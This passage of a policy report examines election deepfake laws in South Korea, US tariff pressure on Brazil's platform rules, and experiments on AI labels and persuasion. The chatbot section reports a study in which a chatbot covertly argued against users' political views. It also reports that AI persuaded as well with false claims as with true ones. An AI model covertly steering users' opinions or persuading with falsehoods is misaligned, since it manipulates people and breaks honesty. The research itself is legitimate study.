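Critics object that the ban covers material that deceives nobody. A candidate's own avatar is illegal in the last 90 days before an election even if it is clearly labelled, and The Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, Deepfakes Like 'AI Yoon Seok-yeol' Banned* presented banning such avatars as the point of the law. The rule probably hurts small parties most, because they cannot afford a film crew. Supporters can point to the fake endorsements of June 2022, which show that a party's own avatar can also mislead. A label would have dealt with most of those cases, but people often crop labels out when they repost a clip.

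The offence is also vague. The statute refers to material that is hard to distinguish from reality, but before the 2025 election the Commission told portal operators that any possibility of misleading voters was enough to break the law, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. These are different tests. A lifelike image of a candidate in a prison cell is hard to distinguish from a photograph, though most voters would know that he was out campaigning. Cartoonists can still draw politicians in prison clothes, as they long have, but someone who makes the same joke with an image generator may face a criminal case.

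Officials say people often ask them why they interfere with posts that fans made out of support. Park Myoung-ho, a political scientist at Dongguk University, told the Korea JoongAng Daily that standards would become clearer as court rulings accumulate. That is probably true, but the burden will fall on the people whose cases set the standards. Verfassungsblog (2024), a constitutional law site, groups the Korean ban with other broad criminal provisions in Asia that work as blanket bans on deepfakes during elections.

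Courts can review the Commission's removal requests, but this can take years. On 13 April 2020, two days before a parliamentary election, the Daejeon commission asked the operator of a women's online forum to delete three posts, none of which involved deepfakes. The operator sued and lost on appeal. The Supreme Court overturned that judgment and sent the case back in December 2025, more than five years after the vote (대법원's *정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025)).

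In 2026 the Commission also damaged its credibility. Some polling stations ran out of ballot papers on 3 June, and in August the Commission accepted that this had broken the rules, though it found no effect on the results. A special counsel, an independent prosecutor whom parliament creates by law for a single matter, then found that local commissions had entered false turnout figures. *Data manipulation found at 30 election commissions* (Yoon, 2026) reported the first 30 commissions, and a week later *선관위 특검, 투표자 수 통계 허위 입력 6곳 추가 확인…총 36곳* (김, 2026) reported a total of 36. The false entries were hourly counts of how many people had voted, not votes for candidates. They still hurt the Commission's credibility because its own staff had published them, and the Commission is responsible for deciding which posts about elections are false.

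### The intelligence service's comments in 2012

South Korea's best-known influence operations did not use AI. Before the presidential election of December 2012, about 70 agents in the psychological warfare division of the National Intelligence Service posted on forums and Twitter under false identities. They praised the conservative government and attacked its opponents, including Moon Jae-in, who lost to Park Geun-hye by 3.5 percentage points. The agency also paid civilians to post, and an internal inquiry in 2017 found that these teams had grown to about 3,500 people.

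Opposition legislators discovered part of the operation eight days before the vote, when they tracked an agent to her flat in Seoul. Three nights before the vote, police announced that they had found no such comments on her computers. Prosecutors later charged the Seoul police chief over the announcement, but the courts acquitted him.

In 2014 a trial court convicted Won Sei-hoon, who had directed the agency, of illegal political activity but acquitted him of breaking the election law. An appeal court convicted him of both in 2015 and sent him to prison. The Supreme Court overturned that judgment because it relied on files from an agent's email account, and the agent would not confirm having written them. In 2017 the appeal court convicted him again, based on a smaller set of Twitter accounts, and sentenced him to four years in prison. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence in April 2018.

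### The "Druking" clicks

The second case involved supporters of Moon, who won the presidency in May 2017. Kim Dong-won, a blogger known as Druking, led a group that used a program called KingCrab to control thousands of Naver accounts. The program clicked "like" or "dislike" on existing comments under news articles so that the ones the group favoured rose to the top, where readers might take them for public opinion. The special counsel counted about 88 million clicks on 1.2 million comments between late 2016 and early 2018.

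Naver reported suspicious clicking to the police in January 2018. Moon's Democratic Party also asked for an investigation into comment rigging, apparently unaware that its own supporters were responsible. Kim Dong-won received a three-year sentence. Kim Kyoung-soo, a close aide of Moon who had become governor of South Gyeongsang province, received two years and lost his office when the Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2021. He denied knowing about the program, but the judges found that he had watched a demonstration, partly on the evidence of server logs that showed a test run during his visit to the group's office.

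The main crime in both men's cases was obstructing Naver's business by interfering with its computers. The courts acquitted Kim Kyoung-soo of a separate election charge. The legal victim was therefore Naver, whose rankings the group had distorted, rather than the voters who read them.

### The newest allegations

In May 2025, days before the presidential election, the investigative outlet Newstapa reported that a conservative group called Rhee Park School had organised people to post comments in favour of the PPP candidate. Police opened an investigation, and the party denied any connection.

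In 2026 Kim Kyoung-soo ran for his old post as governor and lost to the PPP incumbent, Park Wan-su. Six days after the vote, police searched the provincial government's offices over allegations that Park had mobilised officials to make and spread deepfakes against Kim (楊, 2026, *涉Deepfake介選案 韓國警方突襲搜索慶尚南道廳*). The alleged method resembled ordinary campaign work. Former officials and the head of a private firm allegedly recruited a video maker and provided wages and lodging (정, 2026, *전 경남도 공무원 등 '선거법 위반' 구속영장*).

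Someone also filed a complaint against the whistle-blower and the journalists who reported the story. Police cleared them in September because the evidence included signs that officials had ordered the videos (정, 2026, *'박완수 캠프 딥페이크 의혹' 신고자 등 무혐의*). In October, police questioned Park as a suspect for 13 hours. In November, they decided not to refer him to prosecutors but referred 12 others, including current and former provincial officials (이, 2026, *'선거법 위반 불송치' 박완수 지사 "도정 매진*).

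### Why prosecutors could act

One common explanation, that a new government can investigate the old one after power changes hands, only partly fits the 2012 case. Prosecutors indicted Won in June 2013, five days before the six-month limit for election offences ran out, while the president his agency had helped was in office. But the fullest evidence came after Moon took over in 2017, when the agency gave the court transcripts of Won's meetings that it had previously censored.

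The explanation does not fit the Druking case, because Moon was president from the first arrests to the final verdict. Pressure from the opposition, whose floor leader went on hunger strike in May 2018, led parliament to pass a law creating a special counsel. Courts then ruled against both political camps, and sometimes for the defendants, so it is hard to see the courts as tools of either camp.

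Investigators also had records, because Won's staff transcribed the meetings where he gave his instructions and the Druking group left logs on servers in South Korea. Naver, a Korean company whose comment pages the group had manipulated, went to the police itself. By contrast, Brazil's electoral court struggled to get usable data from Meta, and Indonesian coordinators often keep clients and buzzers apart.

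Changes of government can also shorten prison sentences. Yoon Suk Yeol led the 2013 investigation of Won as a prosecutor, but as president in December 2022 he halved what remained of Won's prison term and cancelled the last months of Kim Kyoung-soo's.

The South Gyeongsang case may be the best recent test of whether investigators favour the government. Police serving under a Democratic president spent five months investigating claims that a PPP governor had used deepfakes against a Democratic rival, then declined to refer him.

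## US pressure on platform rules

South Korea prosecuted its own officials for online manipulation without affecting its trade. Rules for foreign-owned platforms are more likely to cause international disputes, because the companies can complain to their own government. In July 2026 the United States imposed a 25 percent tariff on most imports from Brazil, partly because Brazilian courts had ordered American social media companies to remove political posts.

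### How a platform rule becomes a trade dispute

Several US firms, most clearly Google and Meta, own platforms that the four states regulate and also sell the cloud computing and AI models that these states want. The four states also depend on US data centre operators and on Nvidia's chips.

In August 2025, President Donald Trump warned on social media that countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory would face higher tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips. A memorandum he had signed that February treated foreign digital taxes, platform regulation and policies that encourage censorship as one problem.

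If a Brazilian court fines Meta for ignoring a removal order, Meta's only recourse in Brazil is to appeal. But it can also tell US trade officials that the fine is a barrier to American business, and the US government can respond with a tariff on Brazilian goods. Brazilian exporters hurt by the tariff have no stake in content moderation, but they would have a reason to ask their government to give way.

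Washington has used tariffs and sanctions against Brazil rather than restrictions on chip exports. It began requiring licences for some AI chip exports to Indonesia in November 2026, but no official is known to have linked that requirement to platform rules. Restricting chips or cloud services would also reduce American suppliers' sales, which may be why Washington used tariffs first.

### What Section 301 requires

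Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) to act against foreign practices that are "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burden or restrict US commerce. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) explains that a practice can be unreasonable without violating US international legal rights, as long as it is otherwise unfair. A country that complies with its trade treaties can therefore still lose a Section 301 case.

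USTR had used this law on digital policy before, when it investigated digital taxes in Brazil, India, Indonesia and other countries in 2020. It closed the Brazilian and Indonesian cases because neither country had adopted such a tax. It found against India's levy and prepared tariffs, but dropped them in 2021 after a global tax deal.

The new Brazilian case followed a letter of 9 July 2025 in which Trump threatened a 50 percent tariff. *Comments to the U.S. Trade Representative on USTR 2025 0043*, by the American consumer group Public Citizen, lists his three reasons: a supposed trade deficit, the "witch hunt" against former president Jair Bolsonaro, then on trial over an attempted coup, and the Brazilian Supreme Court's rulings on platform liability. The deficit claim was wrong because, as the Brazilian government pointed out, the United States has had a surplus in goods trade with Brazil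 every year since 2008.

USTR opened its investigation six days after the letter. The investigation covered digital trade and payments, tariff preferences for Mexico and India, corruption, intellectual property, ethanol and deforestation. Agency head Jamieson Greer mentioned Brazil's "attacks on American social media companies" first when he announced it (USTR 2025).

### What USTR found, and what it left out

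On 1 June 2026 USTR ruled against Brazil in all six areas. On digital trade, USTR (2026) objected to secret court orders that required US companies to remove political content and suspend the profiles of US residents, sometimes worldwide, without telling the profile owners. It also objected to the penalties, which included fines, restrictions on companies' assets and, in at least one case, the closure of a site.

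*USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, identifies the main cases. Brazil blocked X from August to October 2024 and has suspended the video platform Rumble since February 2025. The block on X covered the first round of the 2024 municipal elections, so it affected an election campaign, although the dispute did not begin with one.

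USTR made no finding on the Supreme Court's June 2025 ruling, which had ended the platforms' strong safe harbour. This was a retreat from the 2025 notice, in which USTR began its digital complaint with that ruling and argued that liability without a court order would lead platforms to remove lawful speech in advance. USTR also did not list the electoral court's AI rules among the practices in its 2026 determination.

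The Government of Brazil argued in its *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026) that the disputed orders came from ordinary proceedings, some of which concerned electoral integrity. It said the orders against X protected an investigation into users who had posted police officers' personal data and threatened them and their families, and that the orders against Rumble arose from a criminal investigation into an organised group. Brazil also said that its law applied equally to domestic and foreign companies, and that USTR had not shown how ordinary compliance costs restricted American commerce.

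### Censorship and discrimination

The strongest US complaint is about secrecy. People cannot easily challenge an order to remove their profile if they do not know that a judge issued it. Brazil answers that confidentiality protects privacy and investigations. That justifies brief secrecy while police collect evidence, but it is a weaker reason for leaving a political commentator uninformed for months. Orders with worldwide effect are also hard to defend because they apply Brazilian law to what people in the United States can read. Brazil would presumably object if a US judge applied American law to what Brazilians can read.

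The claim that Brazil discriminates against US firms is weaker. The largest platforms in Brazil are mostly American, so any strict rule affects American companies most. But in March 2022 Justice Alexandre de Moraes also ordered Telegram, which is not American, suspended for ignoring court orders, and he lifted the order when it complied. Under Section 301, though, USTR does not have to prove discrimination if it can show that a practice is unreasonable.

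The US has also applied this pressure selectively. India's blocking orders under section 69A are confidential too, and its officials can demand removals without a judge, but the published US trade terms with India mention neither practice. Brazil's courts went further in some ways, by shutting down X and suspending the accounts of people living in the United States. But Trump's letter objected to the trial of a political ally as well as the platform rulings, and India was not trying anyone comparable.

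Public Citizen's *Trump Admin Claims That Brazil’s Efforts to Fight Misinformation on Social Media* criticised the findings and described the rules USTR objected to as an attempt to limit political misinformation online.

### Tariffs and sanctions on Brazil

| Measure | Date | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency tariff, which raised the rate on many goods to 50 percent | Announced July 2025 | Invalid since February 2026 |
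| Sanctions on Justice Alexandre de Moraes | 30 July 2025 | Lifted 12 December 2025 |
| Section 301 tariff of 25 percent | In effect from 22 July 2026 | In force |
| Extra duties on aircraft and sugar | Proposed 25 November 2026 | Comments until 30 December; hearing on 14 January 2027 |

Trump imposed the first tariff under emergency powers. The new Section 301 duty partly replaced it (The Star, *Trump administration proposes 25% tariff to punish Brazil over trade practices*, 2026). It was the first major tariff on a single country under Section 301 since the emergency tariffs became invalid (Greenberg Traurig, *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil*, 2026). When Greer announced the final decision on 15 July, he accused Brazil of punishing American companies "for refusing to censor political speech" (USTR, 2026).

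The tariff does not apply to a large share of Brazilian exports. USTR's *Fact Sheet* lists exemptions for beef, orange juice, energy products, aircraft and other goods, mostly to protect American buyers. Silva (2026) reported in *Brazil Awaits US Tariff Offer After Lula Win* that duties of 25 and 37.5 percent covered $10.8 billion of Brazilian exports. That is a little over a quarter of the roughly $40 billion Brazil sold to the United States in 2024.

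The November proposal would close two of the gaps. Finished aircraft would face another 10 percent duty. The Rio Times' *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar* (2026) reports that sugar above the import quota would face a fixed duty of $0.44 to $0.60 a kilogram, which is more than the sugar's price of about 18 cents a pound, or $0.40 a kilogram. Greer said the extra duties were meant to "help bring Brazil to the table", according to Xinhua's *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports* (2026).

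Brazil's government said that the proposal aimed to force changes to its rules on digital commerce, tariff preferences and Pix, the central bank's instant payment system, and that Brazil would not yield (Xinhua, *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs*, 2026). It also said that Washington had promised terms for a trade agreement in August but never sent them. The proposal came two weeks after Brazil's electoral court fined Meta, but the timing alone does not show a connection, and Greer's stated reason was that exports of exempt sugar and aircraft had continued.

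### A judge under sanctions

Moraes had led the inquiries into digital militias and the coup attempt, and had ordered the block on X. The US Treasury's sanctions office used an order on serious human rights abuse and corruption to freeze any property of his under US jurisdiction (OFAC 2025). He was one of only seven people and entities the government added to this sanctions programme in 2025, according to its annual report in the Federal Register (2026). The report describes the programme as advancing an "America First foreign policy agenda, including championing free speech".

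Sanctions of this kind also bar American companies from doing business with anyone sanctioned, so Brazil's dependence on US suppliers affected a judge personally. Brazilian newspapers reported in August 2025 that a bank had cancelled one of his cards, which ran on a US payment network.

The Treasury removed Moraes and his wife from its sanctions list on 12 December 2025, while the two governments were repairing relations, according to Bloomberg's *US Lifts Sanctions on Brazil Judge Who Led Bolsonaro Trial* (2025). Two days earlier, Brazil's Chamber of Deputies had passed a bill to shorten the sentences of people convicted over the coup attempt, and a senior State Department official had welcomed it. Any concession the US pressure won there was a vote on Jair Bolsonaro's punishment, not a change to platform rules.

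### What Indonesia, India and South Korea signed

Indonesia made the most specific concessions. In a July 2025 joint statement, it agreed to remove the tariff lines it had created for digital products, to support a permanent ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, and to give companies certainty that they could transfer personal data to the United States. In return, Washington cut its planned tariff from 32 to 19 percent.

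The full agreement followed on 19 February 2026. Indonesia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against US companies. It also promised not to require US platforms to support Indonesian news publishers through paid licences, data sharing or a share of profits. The second promise undercut a 2024 presidential regulation. The next day the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the agreement was meant to soften.

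India had already repealed its digital taxes. It ended a 2 percent levy on foreign e-commerce companies in August 2024 and a 6 percent levy on online advertising in April 2025, as it was starting trade talks with Washington. In a joint statement in February 2026, the two governments agreed to address "discriminatory or burdensome" practices in digital trade and to negotiate rules later. They also said they expected more trade in GPUs and other data centre equipment. Within a week of the statement, India's IT ministry announced that platforms would have three hours to comply with removal notices.

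South Korea promised in a joint fact sheet in November 2025 that its laws on online platforms and network fees would not discriminate against US companies. A technology agreement signed two weeks earlier combined AI cooperation with a promise to ease burdens on technology companies and digital platforms. In September 2025 Ju Biung-ghi, then the nominee to head the Fair Trade Commission, told legislators that the trade talks made it hard to pursue a law against platform monopolies. In February 2026 the government gave Google conditional permission to export detailed map data, which it had refused in 2016.

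South Korea's government promulgated a law against false information despite US objections. The law, which parliament passed in December 2025, allows courts to award up to five times the damage caused by deliberately spreading false or manipulated information. The State Department said that it would harm American platforms and free expression, and a senior official there complained that it went well beyond deepfakes.

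| Country | US demand | Rule concerned | Connection to elections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | End secret removal orders and penalties | Court orders to X, Meta, Google and Rumble | Direct in some cases | Kept; tariff in force |
| Brazil | Undo new platform liability | Supreme Court ruling of June 2025 | Direct | Kept; no USTR finding so far |
| Brazil | Stop favouring Pix | Central bank payment rules | None | Kept; dispute open |
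| Indonesia | Drop duties and discriminatory taxes on digital products | Customs tariff lines; possible digital tax | None | Conceded |
| Indonesia | Free transfer of personal data | Data protection rules | Slight | Conceded |
| Indonesia | No compulsory support for news publishers | Presidential regulation of 2024 | Indirect | Conceded in the agreement |
| India | End digital taxes | Levies of 2 and 6 percent | None | Repealed |
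| India | Address burdensome digital practices | Not specified | Possible | Talks promised; removal deadline then shortened |
| South Korea | No discriminatory platform laws | Draft competition law | None | Delayed |
| South Korea | Reconsider damages for false information | Network law of December 2025 | Direct | Kept |

### The October 2026 vote in Brazil

Almost immediately after Lula won the runoff on 25 October, Trump said the vote looked "rigged" and that Brazil had used Joe Biden's "playbook" (The Rio Times, *Trump Questions Lula's 51.79% Win in Brazil*, 2026). He gave no evidence, according to Euronews (*Trump says Brazil election looked 'rigged' without giving evidence*, 2026). On 29 October he called the vote a disgrace and said he would talk to Lula, but did not recognise the result (The Rio Times, *Trump Calls Brazil Vote a Disgrace*, 2026).

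These statements are on the record, and they supported Flávio Bolsonaro's refusal to concede, but they did not change the outcome.

Reports that US officials tried to influence the vote beforehand rest on weaker evidence. Most concern threats of new sanctions on Supreme Court judges:

- In June 2026 several Brazilian outlets reported that Washington might sanction Moraes again if he sent Jair Bolsonaro back to prison. Jornal do Commercio's *EUA avaliam Magnitsky a Moraes se Bolsonaro voltar à prisão* (2026) credits the story to the broadcaster SBT News, which cited anonymous US sources. The US government did not comment. Emilio (2026), in *EUA avaliam sanções a Moraes caso Bolsonaro seja enviado de volta*, adds that acts seen as harming the Brazilian right during the campaign could also bring sanctions.
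- In August the Financial Times reported that the US government had discussed new sanctions on Moraes. It cited people familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *US considers new sanctions on Brazilian judge, FT reports* (2026).
- In September the conservative newspaper Gazeta do Povo reported that officials were weighing how sanctions would affect the election, and might wait until afterwards so as not to help Lula (Rechmann (2026), in *EUA avaliam impacto eleitoral antes de apertar cerco ao STF*).

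The June reports all repeat one broadcaster's anonymous sources, so they count as a single piece of evidence. The Financial Times report makes it more likely that officials discussed sanctions. Officials could discuss sanctions without trying to sway voters, but the June account, if accurate, describes a threat meant to affect how judges acted during a campaign. Jair Bolsonaro was still under house arrest in late July, but there is no evidence that the threat played a part.

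The Gazeta do Povo report is the most revealing if it is true, because it describes US officials timing a sanction by its effect on a candidate, although they chose to hold back. In a letter to a Democratic member of Congress, the State Department said that it supported a free election and that serious human rights violations justified sanctions on Moraes (InfoMoney's *Governo Trump diz apoiar eleição livre no Brasil e defende sanções* (2026)). There is no report that the Treasury put him back on the sanctions list before the vote.

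The pressure was useful to Lula. Covington's *Results of US Section 301 Investigation into Brazil* (2026), another law firm's account, describes how he avoided confronting Trump but criticised Secretary of State Marco Rubio and portrayed Flávio Bolsonaro as acting against Brazil's interests. He talked mostly about Pix, which is free and popular. In June the Supreme Court had sentenced Flávio's brother Eduardo to four years and two months in prison for using the threat of US sanctions to influence their father's trial. No one can say how many votes this was worth, but a Brazilian president had little to gain from giving in during the campaign.

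### Whether trade pressure weakens election safeguards

In these four countries, US pressure coincided with concessions on taxes, customs duties, data transfers, payments to publishers and competition law. It did not lead any of them to repeal a rule on campaign content or a removal power used in elections. Brazil's electoral court expanded its AI rules in March 2026, while the Section 301 case was open, and fined Meta in November, while the tariff was in force.

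One reason is that Washington asked for different things. The published terms with the three Asian countries do not mention deepfakes, campaign labels or removal deadlines. Companies had more reason to lobby against a tax on advertising, which takes a share of a platform's revenue, than against labels on campaign videos, which cost it little. The comparison is therefore better evidence of American priorities than of how firmly Indonesia or India would defend an election rule.

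Whether a government can offer to change a platform rule also depends on who controls it. Lula's negotiators could not have promised to reverse Supreme Court orders, because the judges do not answer to them. India's IT ministry writes the IT Rules itself and could have offered a longer removal deadline, but it shortened the deadline instead. Indian officials wanted the power to demand fast removals for themselves, while a digital tax was easier to give up.

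Ju's remark is the clearest case of an official linking a delayed rule to trade, but it concerned competition law. The concession most closely related to elections is the Indonesian clause on news publishers, because newspapers that lose a possible source of income have less money to check candidates' claims. However, the 2024 regulation had not yet brought them much income.

These comparisons cannot detect rules that governments never proposed. Indonesia's draft AI ethics regulation, for example, has no provision on elections. Officials may have left one out to avoid a dispute with US companies, or may never have considered one.

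USTR wrote that it was making no finding on Brazil's platform liability ruling "at this time", which leaves the agency free to add the ruling to the dispute later.

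## Whether labels, bans and fast removals protect voters

US pressure has not made Brazil, India or South Korea drop their rules on AI in campaigns, but voters benefit only if the rules work. Labels are meant to make viewers discount what they see. Bans are meant to keep realistic fakes out of a campaign, especially in its last days, when a candidate has little time to respond. Fast removal is meant to limit how many people see a fake after someone reports it. The best experimental evidence is on labels, partly because any researcher can add one to a picture in an online survey, while only a platform can vary how long a post stays up.

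### How much a label changes belief

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein et al., 2025) reports experiments from late 2023 in which 7,579 Americans saw a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, either without a label or with one of several labels. On average, labels lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. A drop of 0.25 would move a person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 40th.

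The effect on belief depended somewhat on the label's wording. A plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and one reading "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. A label saying both that AI had made the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. The plain label barely changed how likely people said they were to share the post. Labelling rules in Brazil, India and South Korea cover how content was made, not whether it misleads, so they require the weaker wording.

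However, a label's wording may matter less than that experiment suggests. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users a mixture of real and AI-made posts, mostly on politics. The labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" had almost the same effect, lowering belief that the events had happened by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations respectively.

A fake confession is a harder test, because it concerns one person's guilt. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) filmed an actor playing an official who admits to taking a bribe, then made a deepfake version by replacing his face with another actor's. They showed Americans one version or the other, with different warnings, and asked whether the official was guilty. The table gives the share who said yes and cited the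 video as a reason.

| Version shown | No warning | Warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

When background noise hid the incriminating words, only 10.4 percent did so. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's effect. Among viewers who accepted that the video was fake, 45 percent still relied on it to judge the official guilty. Each percentage in the table comes from 34 to 40 people and could be off by about 15 points, but in two other experiments, one American and one British, about half of the warned viewers also relied on the fake. The official and the scenario were invented, so some participants may have treated the video as part of the story.

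This is the best evidence for banning realistic fakes instead of labelling them, as Brazil does in campaign advertising and South Korea does in the last 90 days before an election. The table also shows that mistaken warnings can do harm. Telling viewers that a genuine confession was fake lowered the share who believed it from 90 to 66 percent, which would help a corrupt politician. The British experiment, which used a different video, found only a small drop that could have been due to chance.

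Real labels are easier to miss than experimental ones. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, the researchers showed their warning alone for at least five seconds before the video, and they caution that people may not notice the subtler warnings in a real feed. Label size is still an open question in India, where the IT ministry dropped its proposal for labels covering 10 percent of the image. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which larger, more prominent fact-checking labels had stronger effects, including an unwanted effect on unlabeled posts.

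### What happens to posts without a label

If people get used to labels on AI content, they may assume anything unlabelled is real. The German experiment tested this by labelling only three of the six AI-made images each person saw. People who had seen labels rated the unlabelled images 0.057 standard deviations more authentic, about a fifth of the size of the label's direct effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same pattern in two larger experiments with 11,044 people.

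These two effects give a rough break-even point. If a label lowers belief in a labelled fake by 0.27 and raises belief in each unlabelled one by 0.057, labelling lowers average belief in fakes only when more than about 17 percent of them are labelled (0.057 / (0.27 + 0.057)). Fact-checkers at Lupa found that 54 percent of AI election posts in Brazil had no label, so the labelled share was well above that point. But people who want to deceive have the least reason to label their work, so the share among deceptive fakes could easily be lower. The break-even point could be lower too, because the German researchers found a smaller rise in belief for unlabelled AI-made images alone, and that rise might have been due to chance.

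*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,354 people, found a different side effect of labels. They lowered belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, as intended, but made participants more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures. This is a particular concern in India because a genuine photograph with a false caption needs no AI label, and fact-checkers said most fakes in the 2024 election used simple editing or false captions.

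Labels can also hurt honest campaigns. In the same survey, people doubted true claims that appeared with a labelled AI image. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) reviews several studies that found people interact less with content when it has an AI label, which gives creators a reason not to disclose. A Brazilian party that labels its videos may therefore reach fewer voters than a rival that ignores the rule, unless the court catches the rival.

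### Keeping WhatsApp media away from voters

Labels and removals work worst in private messaging, where many voters in these countries receive political content. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) found that misinformation of all kinds, whether or not it involved AI, made up 26 percent of sampled viral content in India and 30.5 percent in Indonesia. In the study of Indian village groups, less than 1 percent of viral items showed signs of AI.

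*Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of seeing less of this material before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The researchers recruited more than 700 WhatsApp users and offered a random group of them money to turn off automatic downloads of pictures, video and audio for three weeks and not open any manually. After the vote, they showed all participants four true and four false headlines and asked which they had seen and which they believed.

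The people who had given up media remembered fewer of the false rumours, by 0.38 standard deviations, and fewer true stories, though that drop was smaller. On average they were no better at telling true from false, and no less polarised. But those who normally received political content several times a day got better at spotting false rumours, while those who rarely received any got worse.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2024, before elections in Brazil, India and South Africa. The final sample was 2,220 people, including 825 Brazilians and 653 Indians (Ventura and Tucker 2025, *Deactivation Experiments*). Some participants avoided media for four weeks, and others used WhatsApp for only a few minutes a day. According to *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, they saw less misinformation and less uncivil argument but kept up less with political news. Their political attitudes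 did not change, though they reported feeling better.

These participants gave up more content than any removal rule would take off a voter's phone, so the results are discouraging for anyone who expects removals to change minds, but they are not conclusive. Participants' friends and relatives still saw everything and could pass on a rumour in conversation. The 2022 experiment was also small. With 700 people in two equal groups, it would often have missed an effect below about 0.2 standard deviations, which is roughly the size of a label's effect on belief. Finally, an average over weeks of ordinary rumours is weak evidence about a single convincing fake released the night before the vote.

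### Chatbots that persuade

Researchers have measured AI persuasion most carefully in text conversations, which involve no fake video. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with an AI system or a human persuader. Most conversations were about British policy issues, and people rated their agreement with a policy before and after. AI moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a test with real money, AI raised donations to a charity by 21 pence for every £1 that people could give, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

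AI's persuasive advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When held to human speed and length, AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders had told them falsehoods.

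People are much harder to persuade when they have not agreed to a debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 voters in three US states a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a monthly payment by 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points in another group.

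Low exposure explains part of the difference. The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered it, even after the researchers added news items and prompts about the economy. But people who encountered it moved only about 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation, so brief asides also seem to persuade weakly. Users rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

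One point could decide a race as close as the 2024 runoff in Fortaleza. But the researchers chose basic income because few people hold firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

Rules on fake video do little to limit the influence of chatbots, which works through text. Brazil's limits on chatbots come closest to addressing it, but a chatbot might still comply if it spent ten minutes arguing for one candidate's main policy without mentioning the candidate.

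Telling people that they are talking to a machine would not help much. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot moved support for a policy by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 points with one, although 98 percent of those shown the label remembered it. Labels also made no significant difference in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), which tested written policy messages on 1,601 Americans. The messages moved views by 9.74 points on average, according to the 2025 preprint. It makes sense that labels weaken fake images more than arguments, because a video of a bribe is worthless as evidence if someone faked it, while an argument about taxes is as good or bad whoever wrote it.

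Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its effect, so a rule for campaign chatbots would do better to require that notice. Outsiders can also check a chatbot for covert steering by repeatedly asking it the same questions, much as Brazilians compared Meta AI's responses to the two candidates' names.

Regulators still have reason to concentrate on video. A fake clip can reach millions of people who were looking for something else, while a chatbot persuades people who choose to talk to it for a quarter of an hour. The 21-point figure cannot be applied to a clip that someone watches for eight seconds.

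### Whether a ban should start days or months before the vote

Persuasion fades, which is an argument for stricter rules close to a vote. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot praised social media, about 60 percent of the effect remained after three weeks.

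Nobody has shown that the effect of a fake video fades at the same rate, but if it did, a clip posted three weeks before polling day would still have more than half its effect when people voted. Brazil's 72-hour blackout would not cover that clip, though its deepfake ban would if the clip was campaign advertising. South Korea's 90-day ban would cover it. The case for the blackout depends more on the time a candidate needs to answer a fake than on how long voters remember it.

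There is little direct evidence on whether bans reduce the number of fakes. South Korea's removal figures cover only what officials found, so they don't measure how much the ban deterred. A better test would compare how many realistic AI clips of candidates people posted in the weeks before and after 5 March 2026, when the ban began for the local elections.

### What a short deadline does to review

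Removal depends on identifying fakes correctly, and most uploads are not fakes. Suppose users upload 10 million items, of which 0.1 percent, or 10,000, are deceptive fakes. A detector that catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else would flag 9,000 fakes and 99,900 genuine items, so only about 8 percent of its flags would be right.

The result depends heavily on how common fakes are in the material that the detector scans:

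| Share of uploads that are deceptive fakes | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 900 | 99,990 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| 1% | 90,000 | 99,000 | 48% |
| 10% | 900,000 | 90,000 | 91% |

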